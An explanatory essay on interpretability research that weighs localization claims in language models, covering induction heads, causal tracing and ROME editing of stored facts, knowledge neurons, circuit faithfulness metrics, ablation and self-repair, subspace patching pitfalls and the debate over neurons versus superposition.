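How a model is built also affects how much it relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary models with ones that reuse layers or gain depth by duplicating them. When the researchers removed induction heads, the modified models lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary ones, although function vector heads remained important.

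### Two claims, two verdicts

The claim that induction heads match and copy does much better against the markers than the claim that they explain most learning from context.

| Marker | Induction heads match and copy | Induction heads explain most learning from context |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow phenomenon, measured beforehand | Yes: repeating random tokens | No: the two usual measures disagree |
| Ablation and stimulation agree | Yes: removal impairs copying and patching promotes it | Partly: removal hurts some tasks but not others |
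| Neighbour controls | Mostly: random heads matter less, but a nearby MLP layer can matter more | No: in larger models, random heads matter about as much once function vector heads are spared |
| Rescue or transfer | Yes: a patched head brings its token with it | Gap: the best transfers involve other heads |
| Part identified independently of its function | Partly: from parameters in small models, but from copying-like behaviour in large ones | Yes: the scores come from random tokens, not few-shot tasks |
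| Methods with different errors agree | Yes: parameters, attention, ablation, patching | No: ablations conflict, and few-shot learning survived training with little copying |

The first column makes the copying claim look slightly stronger than it is, because the evidence for two of its rows comes from patching. The claim's weakest point is that researchers usually choose the heads by attention alone, and a head can attend to a token and then lower its probability. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Şahin's copy-averse model did this, as did two of the ten in the ordinary one. Heads in a large model therefore need to pass a test of copying as well as one of matching. Even so, the claims about site and function have held up well since 2022, though the claim that particular heads are solely responsible has not, since many heads share the work and others may compensate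 when one is missing (self-repair).

The broader claim holds up best on the measure Olsson and colleagues chose, the prediction of later tokens, and worst on few-shot tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. They did allow for matching by similarity, which is what concept heads and Gao and Gao's readers do, but they argued that the heads that copy random tokens also do this more abstract work. In many cases, different heads seem to do it. Researchers redescribed the motor cortex's function without changing its location, but much of the function attributed to induction heads may belong to other parts of the model.

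Researchers still disagree about how much these heads contribute. One useful test would be to remove token induction heads, class-matching readers and function vector heads separately from the same large models, and compare the effects on tasks with and without the answer in the prompt.

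## Where language models store facts

Induction heads help a model copy an answer from the prompt. But when a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", the answer comes from its training, so the information must be somewhere in its parameters. In the early 2020s several groups tried to find where, and their best-known conclusion was that the middle MLP layers store facts.

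### Restoring the Space Needle

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs of the same sentence:

1. Run the model normally and save the activity of every component.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent the subject, here "The Space Needle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activity of a chosen component at one position, and see how far the correct answer recovers.

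Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for this sentence in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion parameters. It normally gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%, and noise cuts this to 0.1%. Suppose that restoring some MLP activity at the last token of "Needle" brings it back to 47%. That recovers

(0.470 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.51

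or about half of what the noise removed. Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of where restoration helps.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete. Noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring MLP activity at the subject's last token raised it by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention there raised it by only 1.6. They concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the sentence.

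The location was less precise than this may suggest. Restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten at a time. The last token of the subject's name was not always decisive either. In the prompt about Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the effect came from "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric".

Restored activity might also identify only the subject, and later layers could then look up the answer. Meng and colleagues partly tested this by freezing the MLP outputs at that position in their noisy state. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but it still did when they froze attention instead. The MLP layers above them therefore add something the model needs, though it may not be "Seattle" itself.

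### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng and colleagues tested whether these layers store facts by editing one layer to try to change a fact. An MLP layer computes a list of numbers, the activations of its neurons, and multiplies it by a matrix W to produce its output. The researchers treated the activations at the subject's last token as a key, k, that identifies the subject, and the output, Wk, as a record of the subject's properties.

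Their method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). To move the Space Needle to Paris, an experimenter averages its key over many short texts, which gives k\*, and then searches for an output, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C summarizes which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For another subject, with key k, the output shifts by v\* − Wk\* times the fraction

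(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

This fraction is 1 for the Space Needle and close to 0 for a subject whose key has little in common with the Space Needle's, so the edit can leave most other facts unchanged.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME nearly always made a false answer more probable than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases after editing, compared with 78.1% before. When one layer was retrained in the ordinary way instead, the figure fell to 40.4%. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text that credited him with the first vaccine but still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy.

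On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm the tracing. But v\* is whatever output makes the model answer "Paris", so a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, not that it held "Seattle" beforehand.

### Tracing and editing disagree

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect. Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could complete, then edited each one separately at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

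At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in edit success the choice of layer explained, and how much more tracing explained. They tried several editing tasks, including one that imitates tracing by making the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject.

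| Task for the edit | Method | Variation predicted from the layer | From the layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a fact with a false one | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Erase a fact | ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Strengthen a fact | ROME | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Give the fact despite noise | Retraining five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The result in the top row is less dramatic than it looks, because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible rise at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. Success on reworded prompts varied more, but tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points to the 27.9% of variation predicted from the layer alone. Tracing was no more useful for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

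This mismatch may mean that the localization is wrong. Many of the 652 facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and its successor MEMIT edit in GPT-J. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. This is only one example, but a method that locates a stored fact should not give a different layer for each wording.

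Hase and colleagues prefer another interpretation, in which tracing shows where a model's activity carries information about a fact and editing shows where a change can override that fact. On this reading, a successful edit to a layer does not show that the layer stores the fact. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) supports this reading with an experiment on truthfulness. The researchers chose the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while editing random heads this way had little effect. But when the researchers trained the best edit they could find for each set, editing the random heads worked about as well. Editing a single head also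 matched retraining across the whole model for five of 24 heads chosen at random.

Both readings seem partly right. Tracing does not reliably identify a single layer that stores a fact, and a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored it. A broad band of MLP layers could still be an important site. Localization may also help make edits harder to undo. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that edits held up better against rephrasing and retraining when they targeted the components that look up facts, rather than components chosen by tracing effects on the output.

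### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made an earlier, more precise claim in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They attributed each fact to a handful of MLP neurons in BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks. They scored each neuron by raising its activity from zero to its normal level and adding up the effect on the correct answer's probability. They then kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact.

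This left about four neurons per fact, a number that reflects how the researchers set their threshold, which they adjusted until the average fell between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero cut the correct answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect.

The result for removal is less impressive than it sounds. If only one neuron changes, its score is

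∫₀¹ (d/dα) P(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

which is exactly the probability lost when that neuron goes to zero. Dai and colleagues had in effect selected neurons for the property they then tested. Their doubling experiment is better evidence, and so is their finding that the neurons were more active on web texts expressing the fact than on texts that merely mentioned its subject.

Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They found one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less probable, but also "scattered", which is not plural but often comes before plural nouns. Suppressing such neurons changed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect word in at most 5.2% of cases.

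Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The grammar result alone does not show this, because the same layers could store both. The weak effects of editing are stronger evidence against the idea that these layers store knowledge. In earlier tests that they cite, edits to knowledge neurons changed facts in only 1.7 to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

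Recent studies disagree about such neurons. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated Dai's scoring at one layer with 20 prompts, and eight neurons scored highly on at least 16 of them, regardless of the fact. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the correct answer's probability by 8 percentage points, which suggests that they direct information instead of storing it. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found more specific neurons in early layers. Suppressing them impaired a model's recall of facts about one person or place, and activating a single one was often enough to bring up such facts. The effect was clear in Qwen2.5-7B but weaker in other models. These neurons seem to identify a subject rather than store each fact about it.

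### Recall in several steps

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) divides recall into steps, much as Wernicke divided language. It studies GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

Early MLP layers first add many associations to the subject's last token. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 words most strongly represented at that token were related to the subject. Disabling ten early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL cut this share by about 88%, while disabling attention cut it by less than 30%. Information about the relation, here ownership, then reaches the end of the sentence, and attention heads use it to select the right association. Blocking attention from the end of the sentence to the subject in the middle and upper layers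 reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%.

Selecting the requested fact is a substantial part of recall. Just before this step, the correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 possible tokens at the subject's position. In 30% of the cases in GPT-2 XL where attention extracted the answer, an attention head's own parameters also linked the subject to that answer. Reading words from a model's intermediate activity is only approximate, but the experiments that disabled components support the same account. In this account, MLP layers at the subject still matter, but they supply many associations rather than retrieving the requested fact.

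This pattern appears in several models, but not all. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including some that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, and found the early MLP site at the subject's last token in all four. Disabling MLP layers confirmed this. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), however, reports that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

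A model may also store the same fact more than once. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that storage depends partly on the format of the task, so a model may use different parameters to complete a sentence about a fact than to answer another kind of question about it. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes circuits for facts as typically spread over many layers, but notes that studies have consistently linked knowledge to MLP layers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still describes the evidence for MLP storage as strong.

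### What else an edit changes

Editing remains popular despite these doubts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls it an established procedure to locate a component and then intervene on it, though newer methods don't have to use tracing. The method in *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), for example, selects neurons by their contribution to the answer.

Edits often change less than they appear to. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. An edit that made Rome the capital of Canada also failed when they reversed the sentence. Meng and colleagues had already warned that reversed facts need separate edits. The reversal failure is weak evidence against the localization, because models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer that B is A even without editing.

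Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found a more basic problem in nine editing methods. After an edit to change their answer for the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, models also tended to answer "English" when the prompt said that her mother tongue "is not". In Llama-3-8B, this kind of error occurred in 52 to 89% of cases on three datasets, depending on the method. On a fourth it occurred in only 4 to 8%, so the researchers' statement that every method collapsed on every dataset is too strong. The figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how often unedited models complete a negated sentence with the true answer.

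The error is unsurprising because the edit acts at "Darrieux", and in a model that reads from left to right, activity there cannot depend on later words. The key is therefore the same with or without "not", so the edit pushes the model towards "English" either way.

Liu and colleagues also asked edited models to judge whether the new fact was true. After MEMIT edits on one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged the matching statement true only 37.3% of the time. This fits the idea that the model can still reach the old fact by other routes. Liu and colleagues cite other side effects of editing, including harm to models' general abilities, severe deterioration in longer text and a return to the old answer under carefully written prompts.

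### The 2022 claim and the markers

In 2022, the claim that middle MLP layers store facts had several of the markers of localization claims that survived revision. Meng and colleagues measured a narrow outcome, the probability of one word. The layers and positions could be identified without reference to any fact. The researchers used other layers, other tokens and attention as neighbour controls, and they restored saved activity as a form of rescue.

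The claim had little evidence from ablation, because freezing the MLP outputs tested only what happened to restored activity, not what an otherwise normal run needed. It also lacked agreement between methods that err in different ways. Tracing and ROME both showed what activity at a site could produce, so neither could establish how much the model normally relied on that site. Geva's later experiments disabled components and supplied some of the missing evidence.

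Meng and colleagues also did not test the best alternative explanation for their editing results, that a change in one layer can override a fact stored in others. They could have compared tracing with editing for each fact, but they compared averages.

In GPT-type models, a broad band of MLP layers at the subject's last token is probably still one site of factual recall. These layers supply associations, which is close to the function originally proposed for them and explains why restoring activity there brings back the answer "Seattle". Claims about a single layer have held up much less well, and attention heads also appear to store facts. Researchers still disagree about which components matter most in other models, so it remains open whether the claim holds for language models in general.

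## Which tests of a localization work in a trained network

Each marker from the biological cases has a rough equivalent in a language model, usually one that is much cheaper to run.

| Marker | Nearest test in a network |
|---|---|
| Narrow phenomenon, measured beforehand | Score one answer against one alternative on a fixed set of prompts |
| Ablation and stimulation agree | Ablate a part, then patch it or amplify its output (steering) |
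| Neighbour controls | Do the same to random parts of the same kind |
| Rescue or transfer | Run the proposed parts alone, or patch them from another prompt |
| Part identified independently of its function | Choose the part from the model's parameters or from unrelated text |
| Methods with different errors agree | Combine several tests, and repeat them in other training runs and models |

All of these can mislead, and much of the evidence about how comes from a single behaviour of one small model.

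### A circuit for choosing a name

A circuit is a set of parts of a network, and the connections between them, that researchers think produce some behaviour. Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues described one in GPT-2 small in 2022. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers measured the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", then replaced the output of each part outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three different names. The circuit alone preserved 87% of the gap.

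Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied seemingly unimportant details of this test. They replaced the signals along single connections instead of the outputs of whole parts, took the replacements from one other sentence instead of an average, or made the replacements at every word instead of only where the circuit specified. Some versions gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave "John" the higher probability. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%.

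A circuit's score also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

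### Zeros, averages and other prompts

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the removed output. Suppose a head's output is a single number, 12 when the answer is "Mary" and 8 when it is "John". On a prompt where the answer is "Mary", zero ablation removes all 12, including whatever the head contributes regardless of the name. Mean ablation substitutes the average, 10, which removes only the information about which name is right. Resampled ablation substitutes the output from another prompt, here 8, which gives the network evidence for "John".

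Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place these choices on one scale. If *a* is the part's normal output, *m* is the midpoint between its outputs for the two answers and *v* is the replacement, the dose is

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Leaving the head alone gives a dose of 1, replacing its output with the average gives 0, and replacing it with the output for "John" gives −1. Zero ablation gives (0 − 10)/(12 − 10) = −5, which pushes the model five times as far towards "John" as a real sentence about John would. If the head's two outputs were 2 and −2, their average would be 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation would be identical.

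Miller and colleagues think the right choice depends on what the circuit is supposed to do. They recommend zeros if it should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and averages if it only has to choose between names. Two ablations that give different results may therefore be testing different functions, so a localization claim needs to specify which function it refers to.

### Compensation after ablation

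When Wang's group ablated the heads that normally supply the name, other heads took over some of the work. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter language model. For each layer, they measured how much its output added directly to the score of the model's answer and how much that score fell when they ablated the layer. Without self-repair, the fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation also deprives later layers of information, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

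In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the most likely answer also lowered it less. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with losing them. The model also compensated without relearning anything, unlike the rats that lost their reaching zone, because its parameters never changed.

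Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text. The models usually compensated for only part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Rushing and Nanda traced the compensation partly to a step that rescales the model's activity before the final output and partly to small sets of neurons.

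Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for some of these cases. A later neuron may always push against an earlier one, so that removing the earlier signal also removes the opposition to it. They tested this by changing the dose gradually. A true backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then switch on, whereas a standing counterweight should change in proportion to the dose:

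contribution = baseline + γλ

where γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 neurons and other small components in four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others to within a median of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed the rule.

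This is good evidence that some apparent backups were active all along. But the researchers chose the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity, and only asked the models to judge statements true or false, so other self-repair may work differently. Whatever the mechanism, a small effect after ablation is weak evidence that a component does little. Also measuring the component's direct contribution can reveal effects that later components masked.

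### Patching a dormant path

Activation patching usually replaces a part's whole output. A finer version replaces only the activity along one direction, a weighted combination of neurons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a tiny network to show how this can create an effect that the network never normally produces. Neuron 1 follows the input but has no effect on the output, neuron 2 could affect the output but is always inactive, and neuron 3 follows the input and determines the output. The numbers below illustrate the problem.

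| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the output | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Original run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run that supplies the patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of neurons 1 and 2 patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 both patched in full | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum of neurons 1 and 2 is 1 in the original run and 5 in the other run. Patching along the direction of this sum adds 2 to each neuron, which activates the silent neuron and changes the output completely. An experimenter might conclude that these two neurons carry the answer, although replacing both of their values with those from the other run leaves the output unchanged.

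Something similar happened in GPT-2's name task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that in Makelov's experiment, patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the gap between the names by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. A direction that has a larger effect than the whole component is a useful warning sign, but this doesn't settle whether the direction is genuine, because one that Makelov's group considered genuine also had a larger effect than its whole component.

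Makelov and colleagues recommend a more specific check, which is to remove the component of the direction that cannot affect the output and patch again. In the toy network, this leaves only neuron 2, which is silent in both runs, so the effect disappears. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation based on such a patch can still help someone predict and control a model. That is a fair defence of the patch as a tool, but a localization claim is about what the part does in the unpatched network.

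### Circuits that work alone

Wang's group tested whether its circuit could do the task without the rest of the model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked how many circuits could pass such a test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

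The researchers found 85 circuits that each did the task perfectly alone. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logical operations. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms, looked for neurons whose activity matched the steps, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical tasks reduced this number, at least up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

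These counts overstate the difficulty for a real language model in one respect, because matching the network's answers on only four combinations of inputs is an easy test. A richer behaviour would rule out more candidates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also argues that circuits with different structures can implement the same computation. But Méloux and colleagues found different algorithms as well as different locations, so this cannot explain all their results. A circuit that works alone, like the island of hypothalamus that kept its rhythm, shows what its parts can do but not whether the whole system depends on them. Ablating the circuit in the full model tests whether it does.

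### Controls and repetition

Comparing a circuit with random parts of the network is often a weak test, because many parts matter little to any task. Comparing it with the circuits for unrelated tasks is more demanding. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from attention heads and whole MLP layers were consistent within a task, but consisted largely of the same MLP layers whatever the task. Circuits built from single neurons were specific to their task but not consistent within it. A researcher who repeated an analysis with the larger parts might therefore keep finding the same site without learning anything specific to the task.

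Repeating a test in models trained from different random starting points guards against an accident of one training run. It doesn't guard against an error in the test itself, since a patch that activates a dormant path may do so in every model. Heads are also hard to match across runs because their order within a layer is arbitrary. Researchers usually match them by behaviour, so agreement across runs shows that a kind of head recurs but gives little independent evidence of its function.

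### Neurons or directions

Disagreements about circuits depend partly on what counts as a component. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones. A network could therefore represent each concept as a direction spread over many neurons, with slight interference between concepts. To recover these directions, researchers trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list.

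In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata retrained an early image model with newer architectural features, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, 7% had two related jobs and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

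Cammarata attributes much of the apparent muddle to neurons whose function gradually broadens. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single function. A sympathetic reader can find a common theme in almost any list of examples, so predictions are better evidence than labels.

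*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tested such predictions in another Qwen model. Given written descriptions of neurons, a second model could tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. More impressively, when the researchers ablated a neuron, substituting activity simulated from its description undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair.

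Tigges and colleagues also silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of the model's MLP neurons, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation that lists hundreds of thousands of neurons is unreadable, even if each neuron can be understood on its own.

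Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the model's activity. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to prompts about two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it added "John", for John the Ripper and John the author. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

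Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were still spread out, since making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a neuron can have a recognizable function even if no single neuron stores the fact.

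The two views may each be right about a different place in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the lists of numbers that pass between layers, where more compression is needed, but not in the MLP neurons, where interference would disrupt too much computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. Neurons are now much better candidates for natural parts than they seemed in 2023, though only in MLP layers.

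### Models with a known mechanism

Researchers can check their tests on networks whose mechanism they already know, as Jonas and Kording did with the microprocessor. A tool called Tracr turns a short program directly into a small transformer. Miller and colleagues used one that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input of a given length. The connection seems unnecessary under resampled ablation, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

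Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model and a similar one. The methods used resampling, but the researchers graded them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and none recovered it fully. Miller's group made all three methods work with connections and graded them against the circuit that resampling requires, and all three recovered it perfectly. The correct circuit therefore depended on the type of ablation as well as the program.

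Programs compiled in this way don't look much like trained networks. InterpBench, released in 2024, is a compromise, a collection of small transformers trained so that chosen parts carry out the steps of a known program. In 2025 OpenAI instead trained language models with nearly all their connections set to zero. Nobody specified the mechanisms in advance, but the circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, became small enough to follow by hand. Success in either kind of model shows that a test can work when parts are separable, but the parts of an ordinary model may be less separable.

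### Networks as complex systems

Silberstein and Chemero's objection to localization in biology applies to networks too. If a model's behaviour depends on the interaction of millions of neurons, assigning functions to parts may not explain that behaviour, however carefully someone tests each part. Self-repair seems to support this, since a part's apparent importance depends on how the other parts respond.

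But these interactions can be limited and regular. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one layer typically affected only a few later ones, which is roughly what Simon meant by near-decomposability. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, some of the compensation also follows a fixed rule. Researchers can also explain some networks without dividing them into small parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that early studies modelled some networks as machines that move between a limited number of states, which describes the activity of the whole network.

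Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted substantially from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. The reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and to monitor reasoning that the models don't write down. The shift reflects a judgement about urgency more than evidence that decomposition fails, but it suggests that the team doesn't expect a complete decomposition soon enough to meet those needs.

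### Whether the markers predict survival

No published study seems to have tested whether these markers predict which localization claims about networks will last. Miller's group and Hase's group tested the methods behind such claims, but neither followed a large set of claims to see which later researchers upheld.

Such a study would be easier with networks than with animals. Researchers could rerun every test on the same model, and if they included models with known mechanisms, they wouldn't have to wait decades to learn which claims were right. They could mix true and false claims about these models, have another group score the evidence without knowing which claims were true, and count how often each marker identified the true ones.
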